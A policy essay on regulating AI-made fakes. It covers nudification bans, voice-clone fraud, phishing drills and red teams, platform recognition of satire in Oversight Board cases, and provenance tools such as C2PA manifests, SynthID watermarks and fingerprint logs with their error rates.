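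The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of identifiable people. It doesn't cover cartoons, images of nobody in particular, or images made with explicit consent. A provider can apply most of this by checking the photograph, the request and the result, without judging whether the image is satire. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* quotes its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, who considers it far from sufficient to remove images after the harm or be transparent about it. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

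The man who used AI at home to undress his colleague's photograph is probably not a deployer, since the EU's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. His conduct would fall under national criminal law, which varies between countries. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise creating sexual deepfakes, but only if the creator then makes them accessible to the public.

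The campaign group AlgorithmWatch supported a ban on tools because existing rules dealt mainly with dissemination. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the group, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) nevertheless wanted liability only for systems without adequate safeguards, since nobody can rule out every way around them. They argue that anyone who strips the safeguards from an open-source model should be liable instead of the original developer. The regulation takes much the same approach, requiring reasonable measures and taking account of how a provider releases its system.

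They also proposed requiring consent before image tools depict any real person, with an exception for art and satire. Unlike the narrower ban, this would have brought back the problem of the mayor clip, because a provider would again have to tell the satirist from the rival.

Early compliance looks poor. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution was to ask users to confirm that they had consent, which users can do falsely with one click. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One day is too short to judge a law, and enforcement may start with intermediaries. The Commission has already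 asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services.

American federal law instead regulates publication when the images show adults. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image, including a realistic digital forgery. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. Under this statute, the man at home has done nothing illegal until he publishes the image. His colleague then has to discover it before she can request its removal, and other people may save it before the platform takes it down. The removal duty is still worth having because it applies even when the image came from a tool that no regulator can reach.

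### Fraud and forged evidence

In February 2025 fraudsters phoned wealthy Italians in what sounded like the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million. Police later traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it. The fraudsters posted nothing, so no platform had a recording to label, demote or remove, and a duty to disclose would not have prevented the fraud either.

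Moratti could have called the ministry back on a published number, and a bank could have held the transfer for checks. Only the maker of the voice tool could have intervened earlier, if the fraudsters used a hosted one. Such a company can ask the speaker to read out a consent statement before it clones a voice. A tick-box is as weak a safeguard here as it is on a nudifier site. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical barrier to non-consensual cloning.

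Some fraud does start in public. *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the EU accused Meta, in preliminary findings, of letting scam advertisements reach millions of people. A platform that sells an advertisement can check it, even if the theft later happens by phone.

Forged evidence can also bypass platforms entirely. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs gave the court a video that supposedly showed a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice and repeated facial expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake, and dismissed the case in September 2025. Detecting deepfakes by watching closely will become less reliable as generators improve.

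These cases only partly weaken the second premise. The cloned voice and the false witness caused harm only when somebody used them, after they were generated. Defamation law already counts a letter to one third party as publication, and fraud and perjury laws have never required a large audience. A rule that punishes the person who uses a fake can therefore cover private delivery. But the part of the argument that relies on platforms fails in these cases, so the victim can't be warned in time.

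A provider's machine-readable mark has some value here because the recipient can check for it without a platform's help. An insurer could scan every photograph of a dented car for a mark, much as Ball suggests for sworn documents, although finding none would be only weak evidence that the photograph is real.

### Drills, decoys and red teams

A company that wants to know which of its staff would pay a fake invoice usually hires a security firm. Their contract sets out which staff or systems the firm may test, the dates, the permitted methods, and who can stop the exercise. The firm sends the invoice, records who clicks or pays, and tells people afterwards. The contract and the authorisation show that the organisation being deceived has agreed to it, which the prompt used to generate the invoice cannot show. As with intimate images, consent distinguishes proper from improper use better than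 anything in the output does.

Individual employees haven't agreed to the phishing tests their employer authorises, and a test can still treat them badly. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy tested its staff with a fake offer of a $650 holiday bonus, and later apologised. An employer can judge better than an AI model whether a lure is cruel, and employees at least know whom to complain to.

A visible label would ruin the drill, because an invoice headed "AI-generated" would tell employees it was fake. Rules on publication don't cover the drill, since the invoice never leaves the company's mail system and its recipients learn the truth within days. However, the EU's disclosure duty for deployers of deepfakes doesn't expressly depend on public posting, so a drill that used a fake video call from the chief executive might trigger it. Any rule broad enough to cover every private deception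 would also need an exception for authorised tests. Fraud law doesn't need one because it requires dishonesty and an intention to cause gain or loss.

Refusals at generation allow no such exception, because the security firm and the fraudster want the same convincing invoice. Read literally, OpenAI's and Google's rules against deception could both cover the drill, since it is meant to deceive the staff.

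Checking where a fabrication will be used works better than interpreting the prompt. Suppose 900 trainers and 100 fraudsters ask a service for fake invoices, and the service requires them to prove that they control the email domain they want to test. If 95% of the trainers and 2% of the fraudsters pass, 855 trainers and two fraudsters remain, and the fraudsters' share falls from 10% to about 0.2%. The service can also agree to send messages only to that domain. Someone could still copy the text and use it elsewhere, so this works best when the customer can't download the fabrication.

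If providers refused all such requests, the loss might be smaller than the security industry assumes, at least for email. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,000 employees of a Californian health system through ten simulated phishing campaigns. Trained employees had failure rates only 1.7% lower on average than untrained ones. But drills also measure how exposed an organisation is, even if they teach little. And although a trainer can write a fake email by hand, convincingly imitating the finance director's voice is much harder without AI.

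Defenders sometimes plant decoy documents, such as false contracts or passwords, among real files, and an alert goes off when an intruder opens one. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009), by Brian Bowen and colleagues, describes a perfectly believable decoy as one that an intruder, choosing between it and a real document, has only a 50% chance of identifying. A visible label would raise that chance to 100%, as would a machine-readable mark if the intruder had the software to read it. Bowen and colleagues instead hide a code in the decoy that only someone with the defender's key can check, so an intruder's software can't use it to identify the decoy. A law requiring providers to add publicly readable marks to everything would therefore make decoys less effective, even though it wouldn't restrict generating them.

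Red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, sometimes need to produce material that a law forbids. Under the EU regulation, the ban concerning child abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to assess whether a system complies, where national law recognises a defence for such work. Testing nudifier sites from outside is more awkward, because the operators have not invited the testers and using a stranger's photograph would wrong the stranger.

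Mantzarlis avoided this problem by uploading a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None of the ten sites tested rejected it on content grounds, and six produced a nude for free. But the ban protects only identifiable people, so those six results were not violations, and a site could claim that it would have blocked a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process images or create a legal safe harbour for tests with photographs that real people have donated for the purpose.

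## Whether platforms can recognise satire better than AI models can

Satire is a hard test of the third premise, that platforms are in a better position than AI models to judge a fabrication.

Satire deliberately exposes real people, organisations or events to ridicule, using devices such as irony and exaggeration. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from earlier research on news articles. Parody imitates a particular work or style, such as a campaign advert, for comic effect, and much of it is also satire. A hoax is a fabrication that its maker wants people to believe, sometimes only until the maker reveals it. One clip can be more than one of these. For example, the rival's helper may want to ridicule the mayor and also hope that some voters think the confession is real.

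### Intent, cues and audience

People who argue about whether a clip is satire may be arguing about what its maker intended, about the cues in the clip, or about what viewers understood. These can come apart. A satirist may leave out every cue because the joke is funnier that way, and a clip full of cues can still fool someone who watches four seconds of it on a bus. AI models, platforms and courts have different evidence about each:

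| | AI model | Platform | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intent | What the user says | Caption and account history | Testimony, messages and drafts |
| Cues in the work | Those in the prompt and the output, but no later edits | Those in the posted file | Those in the posted file and any earlier versions |
| Audience's understanding | None | Comments, reactions and reports | Witnesses, surveys, or a judge's idea of a reasonable viewer |

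A court has the best evidence of intent, but usually gets it months after the clip has spread. The platform has the caption and the account's history as soon as someone uploads the mayor clip. An account that has posted sketches about the town council for five years is probably joking again. The comments come later, and they help if people are asking who did the voice or demanding that the mayor resign. Reports are harder to interpret, since the mayor's supporters might report a joke because they dislike it. Reach shows how much a mistake would matter, but only after many people have seen the clip.

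Much of this evidence disappears if someone downloads the clip and posts it again. The downloaded file keeps any cues in the picture or soundtrack, but loses the caption, the original account and the comments.

### The Harris video

In July 2024 Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, released the first advert of her presidential campaign. A day later Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, posted a version in which an AI imitation of her voice calls President Biden senile and Harris "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls disclosed on both YouTube and X that it was a parody, according to a fact-check by the television station ABC10, and wrote on YouTube that he "had to produce a parody". YouTube's copy also had a label for altered or synthetic content.

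That evening Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video there with only the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. By Monday the post had more than 123 million views, according to Swenson's (2024) *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*. Musk had clarified what the video was by late Sunday, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. X's rules prohibited synthetic media that might deceive people and lead to harm, but allowed it with a clear notice that it was parody or edited. Musk's post broke the rules because it had no such notice, according to Leiden University's *Does Elon Musk have to abide by his own code of conduct on X* (2024).

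The maker's intent is unusually well documented for this clip, and the cues that it was a parody were strong. Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* found the parody "fairly self-evident" from watching the roughly two-minute clip. But someone who scrolled past after ten seconds would have seen real campaign footage and heard a familiar voice. The view count doesn't show how many people believed it, and neither does a laughing emoji, which people also attach to real blunders.

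An AI model might well have recognised this parody. Kohls needed a script for the fake voice, and a script in which a politician claims to be a diversity hire is obviously mockery. But no model could have predicted that Musk would share the result without the notice. X could see at once that he had. It also had Kohls's own post on its servers, so it could have matched the two files and copied the notice to Musk's post. X didn't need to be better than the model at recognising satire, because it could see how people were presenting the clip.

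That advantage has limits. If Kohls had posted only on YouTube, X would have had no notice to copy. The premise also assumes that a platform is willing to judge, which is a lot to assume when the person who shared the clip owns the platform. (The video later featured in a constitutional challenge to California's deepfake laws.)

### How well software detects satire

No platform can have people watch every clip, so software does most of the judging. Early results on news and satire articles were promising. Stöckl (2018), in *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, trained simple classifiers on about 60,000 articles from satirical websites and ordinary news outlets. On a random sample set aside for testing, 98.7% of the articles the classifiers flagged were satirical, and they found 95.2% of the satirical ones.

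However, a random test sample contains articles from the same websites as the training data, so a classifier can score well by learning each site's house style. *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features* (2017) warned that a classifier may then learn to recognise the site rather than the satire, and kept each satirical source in only one of its training, validation and test sets. Ionescu and Chifu (2021) did the same with the 11,570 French articles in *FreSaDa* to avoid "unreasonably high accuracy rates".

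*Towards Detecting Harmful Agendas in News Articles* (2023) tested two versions of a satire classifier. Both scored about 95 out of 100 on the validation set, but only 67 and 73 on articles from new sources, and 51.5 each on a further collection. The paper attributes the lowest scores to differences in writing, since the satire in the training data came from higher-quality websites than many in that collection.

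A platform can legitimately recognise satire by its source, though researchers regard this as a kind of cheating. Coming from a famous satirical site's own account is excellent evidence that a post is satire, and an AI provider rarely has comparable evidence. This method fails when a satirist is new and has no history, or when a stranger reposts a famous satirist's work.

Newer language models contain far more information about the world than those classifiers did, but they still make many mistakes when given only one sentence. Smădu and colleagues took about 13,900 hand-labelled sentences from satirical and ordinary Romanian news sites and replaced the names with tags. They then translated parts of the sentences into English, German, French or Italian, because multilingual speakers often mix languages. Human annotators checked a sample of 715 and kept 391 as a more reliable test set.

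The benchmark's main score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, so a model has to do well on both satirical and factual sentences. Without training on the task, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 68.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini 69.5%. Training raised Gemma to 77.5% on the full test set and 72.6% on the human-checked one. The newer GPT-6 Luna labelled 48.5% of the factual sentences satirical, but only 10.1% of the satirical ones factual.

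Suppose a platform used a model with those error rates to decide which reported clips to exempt as satire, and that 300 of 1,000 reported clips were satirical. The model would exempt about 270 of the 300, but it would also exempt about 340 of the other 700. More than half of the exempted clips would therefore not be satire.

A real platform should do better than this, because single sentences with the names removed are unusually hard to classify. "I'm the ultimate diversity hire" is parody when a fake Harris says it and ordinary abuse when an opponent says it about Harris, and replacing names with tags hides the difference. Smădu and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Li and others, in which models that used both image and text detected satire better than models that used only one. A platform usually has both the picture and the caption, so that result favours the third premise.

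In another respect, these tests are too easy. Most compare satire with genuine news, whereas a platform has to tell satire from hoaxes, which are also false. Stöckl's classifier couldn't do that, because the study used satirical articles as its examples of fake news. *Deceptive Humor* (2025) comes closer to the platform's problem because it consists of jokes built on false claims. Nine older language models graded how satirical each comment was on a scale from 1 to 3 and were right between 30% and 42% of the time, when guessing would score about a third. One comment, which joked that nudity seemed to be the new immunity booster, is labelled highly satirical in the dataset, but a model gave it the lowest grade, apparently because the satire was indirect.

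None of this shows that a platform's software recognises satire better than a provider's. Both companies can use the same language model, so any advantage must come from the platform's extra evidence, which helps only if a person or program examines it.

### What Meta did with its evidence

The Oversight Board reviews content moderation on Facebook and Instagram, and its decisions show what one company, Meta, does with that evidence. Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but may reject its wider recommendations. The decisions give an unusually detailed picture of how Meta decides, but they can't show how often it gets satire wrong, because the Board chooses cases that are difficult or important.

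In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic AI video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and one other person reported it, but Meta's systems sent neither the reports nor the later appeals to a human reviewer. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta decided that the video needed no AI label. According to the Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), Meta reasoned that the video had not been posted during an election or crisis, had received little engagement and was satirical. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) puts the last point more cautiously, saying that the video "seems intended for comedic effect".

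The rest of the post makes that reading doubtful. The caption accused the councillor of tax evasion without evidence. The same album contained a second video, with apparently AI-made audio of a protester praising Antifa, and a seemingly genuine photograph that named several women at a protest against the far right. With this context, which a platform has and an AI model lacks, the post looks more like a campaign against the councillor than a comedy sketch.

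On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video. According to *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a majority considered it hate speech against refugees as a group. If it had not been hate speech, a majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. A minority thought the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech. Other members preferred a milder "AI Info" label, and others would have removed it as misinformation. The members had the whole album and months to think about it, so a lack of context can't explain their disagreement.

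Another case concerned an eight-second AI video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, then the opposition leader, in an exaggerated rage. Meta again thought the video seemed intended for comedic effect. In three weeks, 209 users reported it. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated system left the video up. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) records over 100,000 views and over 3,000 reactions, more than 1,400 of them laughing faces. These figures fit Meta's view but don't prove it, because people who thought the rage was real might have laughed too. The reports are just as ambiguous, since users gave reasons ranging from fraud to hateful conduct.

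The Board never ruled on the Magyar video, because the user deleted it. Hungarian fact-checkers had already traced it to an influencer associated with Megafon, a network that promotes Fidesz, the party opposing Magyar. The Board's announcement of the case described a joke about automated campaign calls, but EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checkers, told the Board that the rage in the video concerned a leak of personal data about 200,000 of Magyar's activists and supporters. A moderator who doesn't follow Hungarian news would probably have missed this too. EFCSN also points out that mocking politicians is one of the most effective ways of campaigning, so a clip that is meant to be funny isn't necessarily harmless.

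Meta also makes the opposite mistake of removing satire. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) reports that Meta took down a satirical image of Harris and the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz, and reversed the decision only when the Board raised the case. In October 2026 the Board found "recurrent enforcement failures" around the American and Brazilian elections, some of which suppressed political speech while others left harmful content up. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that Meta apologised for temporarily deactivating No Kings, an Instagram account named after protests against President Trump. Meta blamed automated systems that reacted to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting, so its systems made the wrong decision using the kind of reach and activity signals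 that only a platform has.

The third premise therefore describes what platforms could know better than what they do. In the councillor's case, Meta had the caption, the album and a complaint from the person depicted, but no human looked at any of it until the Board asked. A provider that refused to generate the video would at least have made a judgement, though a cruder one.

### Judging the person who shares

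If the facts about a clip depend so much on who posts it and how, platforms could base their rules on the act of posting. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) defend a version of this in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, arguing that platforms should apply the same rules to all content, whether or not somebody used AI to make it. A fake recording of a politician discussing electoral fraud does the same damage if an impressionist made it, so they consider rules that treat AI content more harshly arbitrary.

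They also find such rules too narrow. Meta's old policy on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying words they had not said, with an exception for parody and satire. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), an altered video of Joe Biden stayed up partly because it was not made with AI. Meta has since broadened the policy. Fisher and colleagues think that any platform trying to cover every harmful use of AI would end up repeating its whole rulebook, when it could apply its existing rules on misinformation, harassment and hate speech.

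Labels complicate this because they can change what a post means. If the maker labels the fake recording as AI-made, viewers may understand it as satire. If the platform adds the label later, viewers may take the recording for a failed attempt at disinformation. Either way, they are less likely to be misled. Fisher and colleagues argue that once viewers know content is AI-made, attention should turn to what the person sharing it is doing, such as endorsing a claim, mocking it or warning others about it.

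Their account justifies removing a post only if it does harm and the person who posted it breached a duty, for instance by deceiving people deliberately, recklessly or negligently. On this view, Kohls's labelled post and Musk's unlabelled one need separate judgements even though the video is the same. Kohls gave viewers the information they needed. The platform would have to decide whether Musk was careless enough in omitting it to breach a duty to them.

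A difficulty arises when a neighbour sincerely believes the mayor's confession and passes it on. The neighbour may have done nothing wrong, so the account seems to protect the post, even though the post deceives people as effectively as the rival's would. Fisher and colleagues accept that moderation on a huge scale will sometimes remove blameless people's posts. A label seems better in this case because it corrects viewers' belief without accusing the neighbour of anything.

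The Oversight Board has moved in the other direction. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), it criticised Meta for leaving an AI video of the 2025 Israel-Iran war without a "High Risk AI" label and called for a separate set of rules on AI-made content. Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because Fisher and colleagues approve of labels that tell people where content comes from and object to separate rules on what platforms should remove. But in September the Board also asked for heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content. The principle Fisher and colleagues propose would apply the same penalties to someone who repeatedly shares deceptive videos edited by hand, and it is hard to see why that person should face lighter ones.

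### Labelling all AI-made content alike

A platform could avoid much of this by labelling everything AI-made, much as Stewart and Littau suggest, and letting viewers decide what is funny. Meta currently reserves its informative label for content with a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on a matter of public importance". Comic intent counts as a reason to think the risk is lower, which is why Meta did not label the councillor's video.

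EFCSN wants a label on any realistic AI content that people could reasonably mistake for real events, even if it is meant as a joke. It says a label "doesn't defuse the joke", though this is truer of a sketch than of a deadpan parody. It also wants the label where people will see it, because many Hungarian creators had put theirs at the end of a caption, where viewers had to click to find it.

This proposal deals well with the uncertainty about intent, but it has a practical weakness. Labelling at scale would cost almost nothing if software could reliably detect AI content, but EFCSN admits it knows of no software that can. The proposal also still requires someone to judge whether viewers could take a clip for real. The EU AI Act requires a similar judgement, because it relaxes its disclosure duty for "evidently" satirical works.

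A platform that uses a uniform label still has to decide whether to remove a clip or limit its reach. If the mayor asks it to take down the labelled confession two days before the vote, it has to say yes or no. If it shows all labelled content to fewer people, the satirist and the rival both lose viewers. If it limits only deceptive clips, it has to decide which those are. A label also doesn't prevent every harm. In the majority's view, the councillor's video would have been hate speech with any label on it.

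Even for removal, platforms don't always need to know what the maker intended. TikTok's rules, as Fisher and colleagues describe them, ban false content that may cause significant harm "regardless of intent". Under a rule like that, the platform has to estimate what viewers will believe and what they might do as a result. It can use comments, reactions and viewing figures, while the AI model that made the clip has no information about the audience.

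Penalties for accounts are different, because it would be unfair to punish the neighbour and the rival alike for posting the same file. To tell them apart, a platform has to look at who posted the clip first, what they wrote and whether they have done it before. Meta had all of that information for the councillor's video. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reports that the Board has asked the company to prioritise reported AI content.

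## How machine-readable marks and visible labels work together

A labelling rule depends only on the mayor clip's origin, so it avoids the need to judge the clip's purpose, which AI models and platforms both do badly. But before a platform can label the clip, its software has to identify it as AI-made. Providers can make a file identifiable by attaching signed metadata, embedding a watermark, or keeping a record of what they generate.

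### Signed metadata

Content Credentials store a file's history in a record called a manifest. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim that ties the assertions together; and a digital signature on the claim. Every manifest needs at least two assertions. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other contains a hash, a short string that software computes from the file's data. Even a slight change to that data produces a different hash, so the manifest matches only one exact version.

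The provider signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms who holds that key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's website is genuine.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, describe how software checks a manifest:

1. It looks for a signed manifest in the file. If there isn't one, this method has nothing to report.
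2. It verifies the signature and checks that the signer has a valid certificate and appears on a list of trusted signers. Without this step, anyone could write a manifest in a provider's name.
3. It computes the file's hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. If they differ, someone has changed the file since the provider signed it.

A file that passes the signature check hasn't changed since it was signed, but the signer's statements about it may still be false. C2PA says its credentials are not a judgment of whether the information in them is true. Young and colleagues trust these credentials most when a company creates the content and signs it in a well-protected data centre. The owner of an ordinary PC controls every program on it, so they could get a false statement signed with a genuine key.

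### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive changes that destroy metadata. Google's system, described in *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), uses two neural networks. The encoder changes an image's pixels in ways that people can't see. The decoder scores any image for how strongly it seems to contain the watermark, and the detector reports a watermark if the score is above a threshold.

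The score is statistical, so there are two kinds of error. An unmarked image that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a marked image that scores below it, perhaps after heavy editing, is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Gowal and colleagues compared the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners with seven other watermarks. They set each detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, then applied 30 common edits, such as crops, filters and compression, to 10,000 photographs. SynthID's detector found 99.98% of the marked images, while the others found between about 66% and 91%. With every edit at its harshest setting, SynthID's detector found 99.7% and the others found 54% to 83%. These are the developer's own results, and they cover everyday edits, not attempts to remove the watermark. The researchers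 consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

Even a watermark detector with a 0.1% false positive rate can make a lot of mistakes when few images carry a watermark. Suppose 1,000 images in a million have one. The detector would find nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 999 of the other 999,000, so about half of the images it flagged would have no watermark. One remedy is to let the detector abstain when a score is ambiguous.

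Some detectors give false positives much more often. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) found that detectors for TrustMark, an open watermarking system, reported watermarks in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. A watermark can carry a short message, such as an identification number, and the paper recommends checking for the expected message instead of accepting any message.

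Providers can also watermark sound by altering the waveform. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* notes that Google handles a video's frames and soundtrack separately, so Google's detection tool may find a watermark in ten seconds of audio and none in the picture. That would help with videos like the Harris parody, which put an AI voice over real campaign footage.

Text is harder to watermark than images. Young and colleagues point out that paraphrasing weakens any text watermark and that short passages are difficult to check. In August 2026, Google told developers that no public tool could check text from its hosted Gemini models for a watermark. A fake invoice made by an image generator can carry an image watermark, but one that a user types up from a chatbot's answer probably carries nothing a recipient could check.

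### Fingerprints and logs

A provider can also keep a log of its output without adding anything to the file. It computes and stores a fingerprint of each image or clip, which is a short code that changes little when someone makes minor edits. A platform can then compute the fingerprint of an upload and check whether the provider has a close match.

Nobody can strip a fingerprint from a file, because it isn't stored there, but a big enough edit will change it. The main difficulty is that false matches become more common as the log grows. If each comparison has a one in 10 million chance of a false match, searching a log of 10 million files produces one false match on average, and searching 100 million produces ten. At that one in 10 million rate, the best method that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested recognised 75.5% of altered images, and the best one whose licence allows commercial use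 recognised 65%.

Combining methods helps because they tend to fail on different files. But when Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered images, the two together identified only 69% of the copies. Young and colleagues would reserve fingerprints for human investigators, who can examine a possible match, rather than base public labels on them.

### From export to display

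The mayor clip may leave the provider with all three safeguards and reach viewers with none that the platform can use:

| Step | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export from the generator | Provider signs a manifest | Provider embeds it | Provider logs it |
| Editing | Some editors add a new manifest, others break or drop the old one | Usually survives small edits, but not always a heavy crop | Usually still matches after small edits |
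| Screenshot | Lost | Often survives | Often still matches |
| Upload and compression | Platform may delete or invalidate it | Usually survives unless compression is heavy | Usually still matches |
| Display | Platform may not read the format | Platform needs the right detector | Platform needs access to the log |

A file's provenance record can survive editing. C2PA recommends that an editing program write a new manifest when the user exports a file, and the new manifest can refer back to the old one. A program that ignores the standard may leave a manifest whose hash no longer matches the file.

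Cropping, a common edit, can defeat a watermark. In July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's new detector on 40 images from Meta's own generator (*Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*). The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) also saw Google's detector miss an AI image after someone photographed it on a screen.

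If the metadata is gone but the watermark survives, the platform can use the watermark to find a copy of the manifest stored online. But the hash in that copy won't match a compressed file, and Young and colleagues advise against showing the public a result unless the hashes match. Under that standard, a screenshot from the mayor clip would get no label even with its watermark intact. The standard makes sense for certifying that a news photograph is unaltered, but it seems too strict for telling viewers that a clip is AI-made, since compression doesn't change how the clip was made.

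A platform can also fail to label content whose mark is intact. IPTC (2026), which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, looked at why some platforms missed marks in a test that March. Instagram seemed to read IPTC's own field but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn seemed to do the opposite. Pinterest read both, but recognised OpenAI's simpler manifests and not Google's. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, requires software to support only one version, and lets it treat a manifest with unsupported features as having unknown provenance. A provider and a platform can therefore both follow the specification and still leave the viewer with no label.

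### Why platforms depend on providers

If nobody marked the mayor clip, the platform can ask the person posting it whether it is AI-generated, though that person may lie. It can also use a general AI detector, which looks for traces that generators tend to leave. Young and colleagues speculate that proprietary detectors reach about 95% accuracy on output from known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. They cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult tests, and other work in which some detectors caught fewer than 30% of deepfakes after attacks.

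Even a detector with 95% accuracy is not good enough for automatic labels. If 95% accuracy means that it wrongly flags 5% of real images, a platform that receives ten million real images a day would mislabel 500,000 of them. A watermark detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would mislabel 10,000.

Content that mixes real and AI-generated material is especially hard to detect. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that detectors recognised real images better than fake ones, and that most missed AI alterations to real photographs. The White House had posted an altered picture of an arrested woman, and most detectors classified it as real.

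A platform can reliably label only what a provider has marked, so a labelling rule for platforms needs a marking rule for providers. Lawmakers who want reliable labels therefore have to regulate generation to some extent, though a provider can mark content without judging anyone's purpose. EU law already combines the two kinds of duty.

### Which step limits labelling

A platform's labelling rate, the share of AI-made posts that it labels, is the product of three shares:

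*labelling rate = share from tools that add marks × share of those marks that survive × share of surviving marks that the platform reads and displays*

Suppose people post 1,000 fakes on a platform. Tools that add machine-readable marks made 60% of the fakes, 70% of those marks survive, and the platform reads 50% of the surviving marks and displays labels for them. It therefore labels 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 210 fakes, or 21%, even though each of the three shares is at least half.

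| What changes | Calculation | Fakes labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 210 |
| Every tool adds marks | 1,000 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 350 |
| Every mark survives | 1,000 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 | 300 |
| The platform displays every surviving mark | 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 1 | 420 |

The lowest share limits the result most, so in this example requiring platforms to read and display marks would help more than any other single change. But it would still leave 580 fakes unlabelled. As long as 40% of fakes come from tools that add no marks, the labelling rate can't exceed 60%, whatever the platform does.

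The average also hides a difference between honest users and deceivers. Suppose that deceivers posted 200 of the 1,000 fakes, and that they prefer tools without marks and try to remove any marks they get:

| | Honest users | Deceivers |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes posted | 800 | 200 |
| From tools that add marks | 560 | 40 |
| Marks that survive | 410 | 10 |
| Labelled | 205 | 5 |
| Labelling rate | 26% | 2.5% |

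If the platform displayed every surviving mark, it would label 10 of the deceivers' fakes instead of 5. The lowest share for deceivers is the first, the 20% of their fakes that come from tools that add marks. Making more companies add marks would raise this share only if deceivers didn't move to an open-weight model that adds none.

The second share is also hard to raise for this group because, according to Young and colleagues, sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible marks. Better watermarks are therefore most useful to honest users who crop a picture before posting it.

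### Detectors in 2026

In August 2026 the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors at thirteen companies with AI generators, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven didn't appear to have one, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. They ran 243 tests on the other six companies' detectors, and Indicator reports that they fooled all but one of the detectors. Only one detector recognised every image its own company's tool had made.

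Because a single miss counts as a failure, the result doesn't show how often each detector fails. A company without a public detector may still mark its output and give platforms a private way to read the marks. But a journalist or voter who wants to check the mayor clip can't use those private tools, and more than half of these companies offer no public detector.

Someone checking a clip of unknown origin also has to guess which company's detector to try, because most detectors recognise only certain companies' marks. This is improving. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs agreed to adopt SynthID. In October, Google gave everyone access to a detector that covers several companies. Meta still uses its own watermark.

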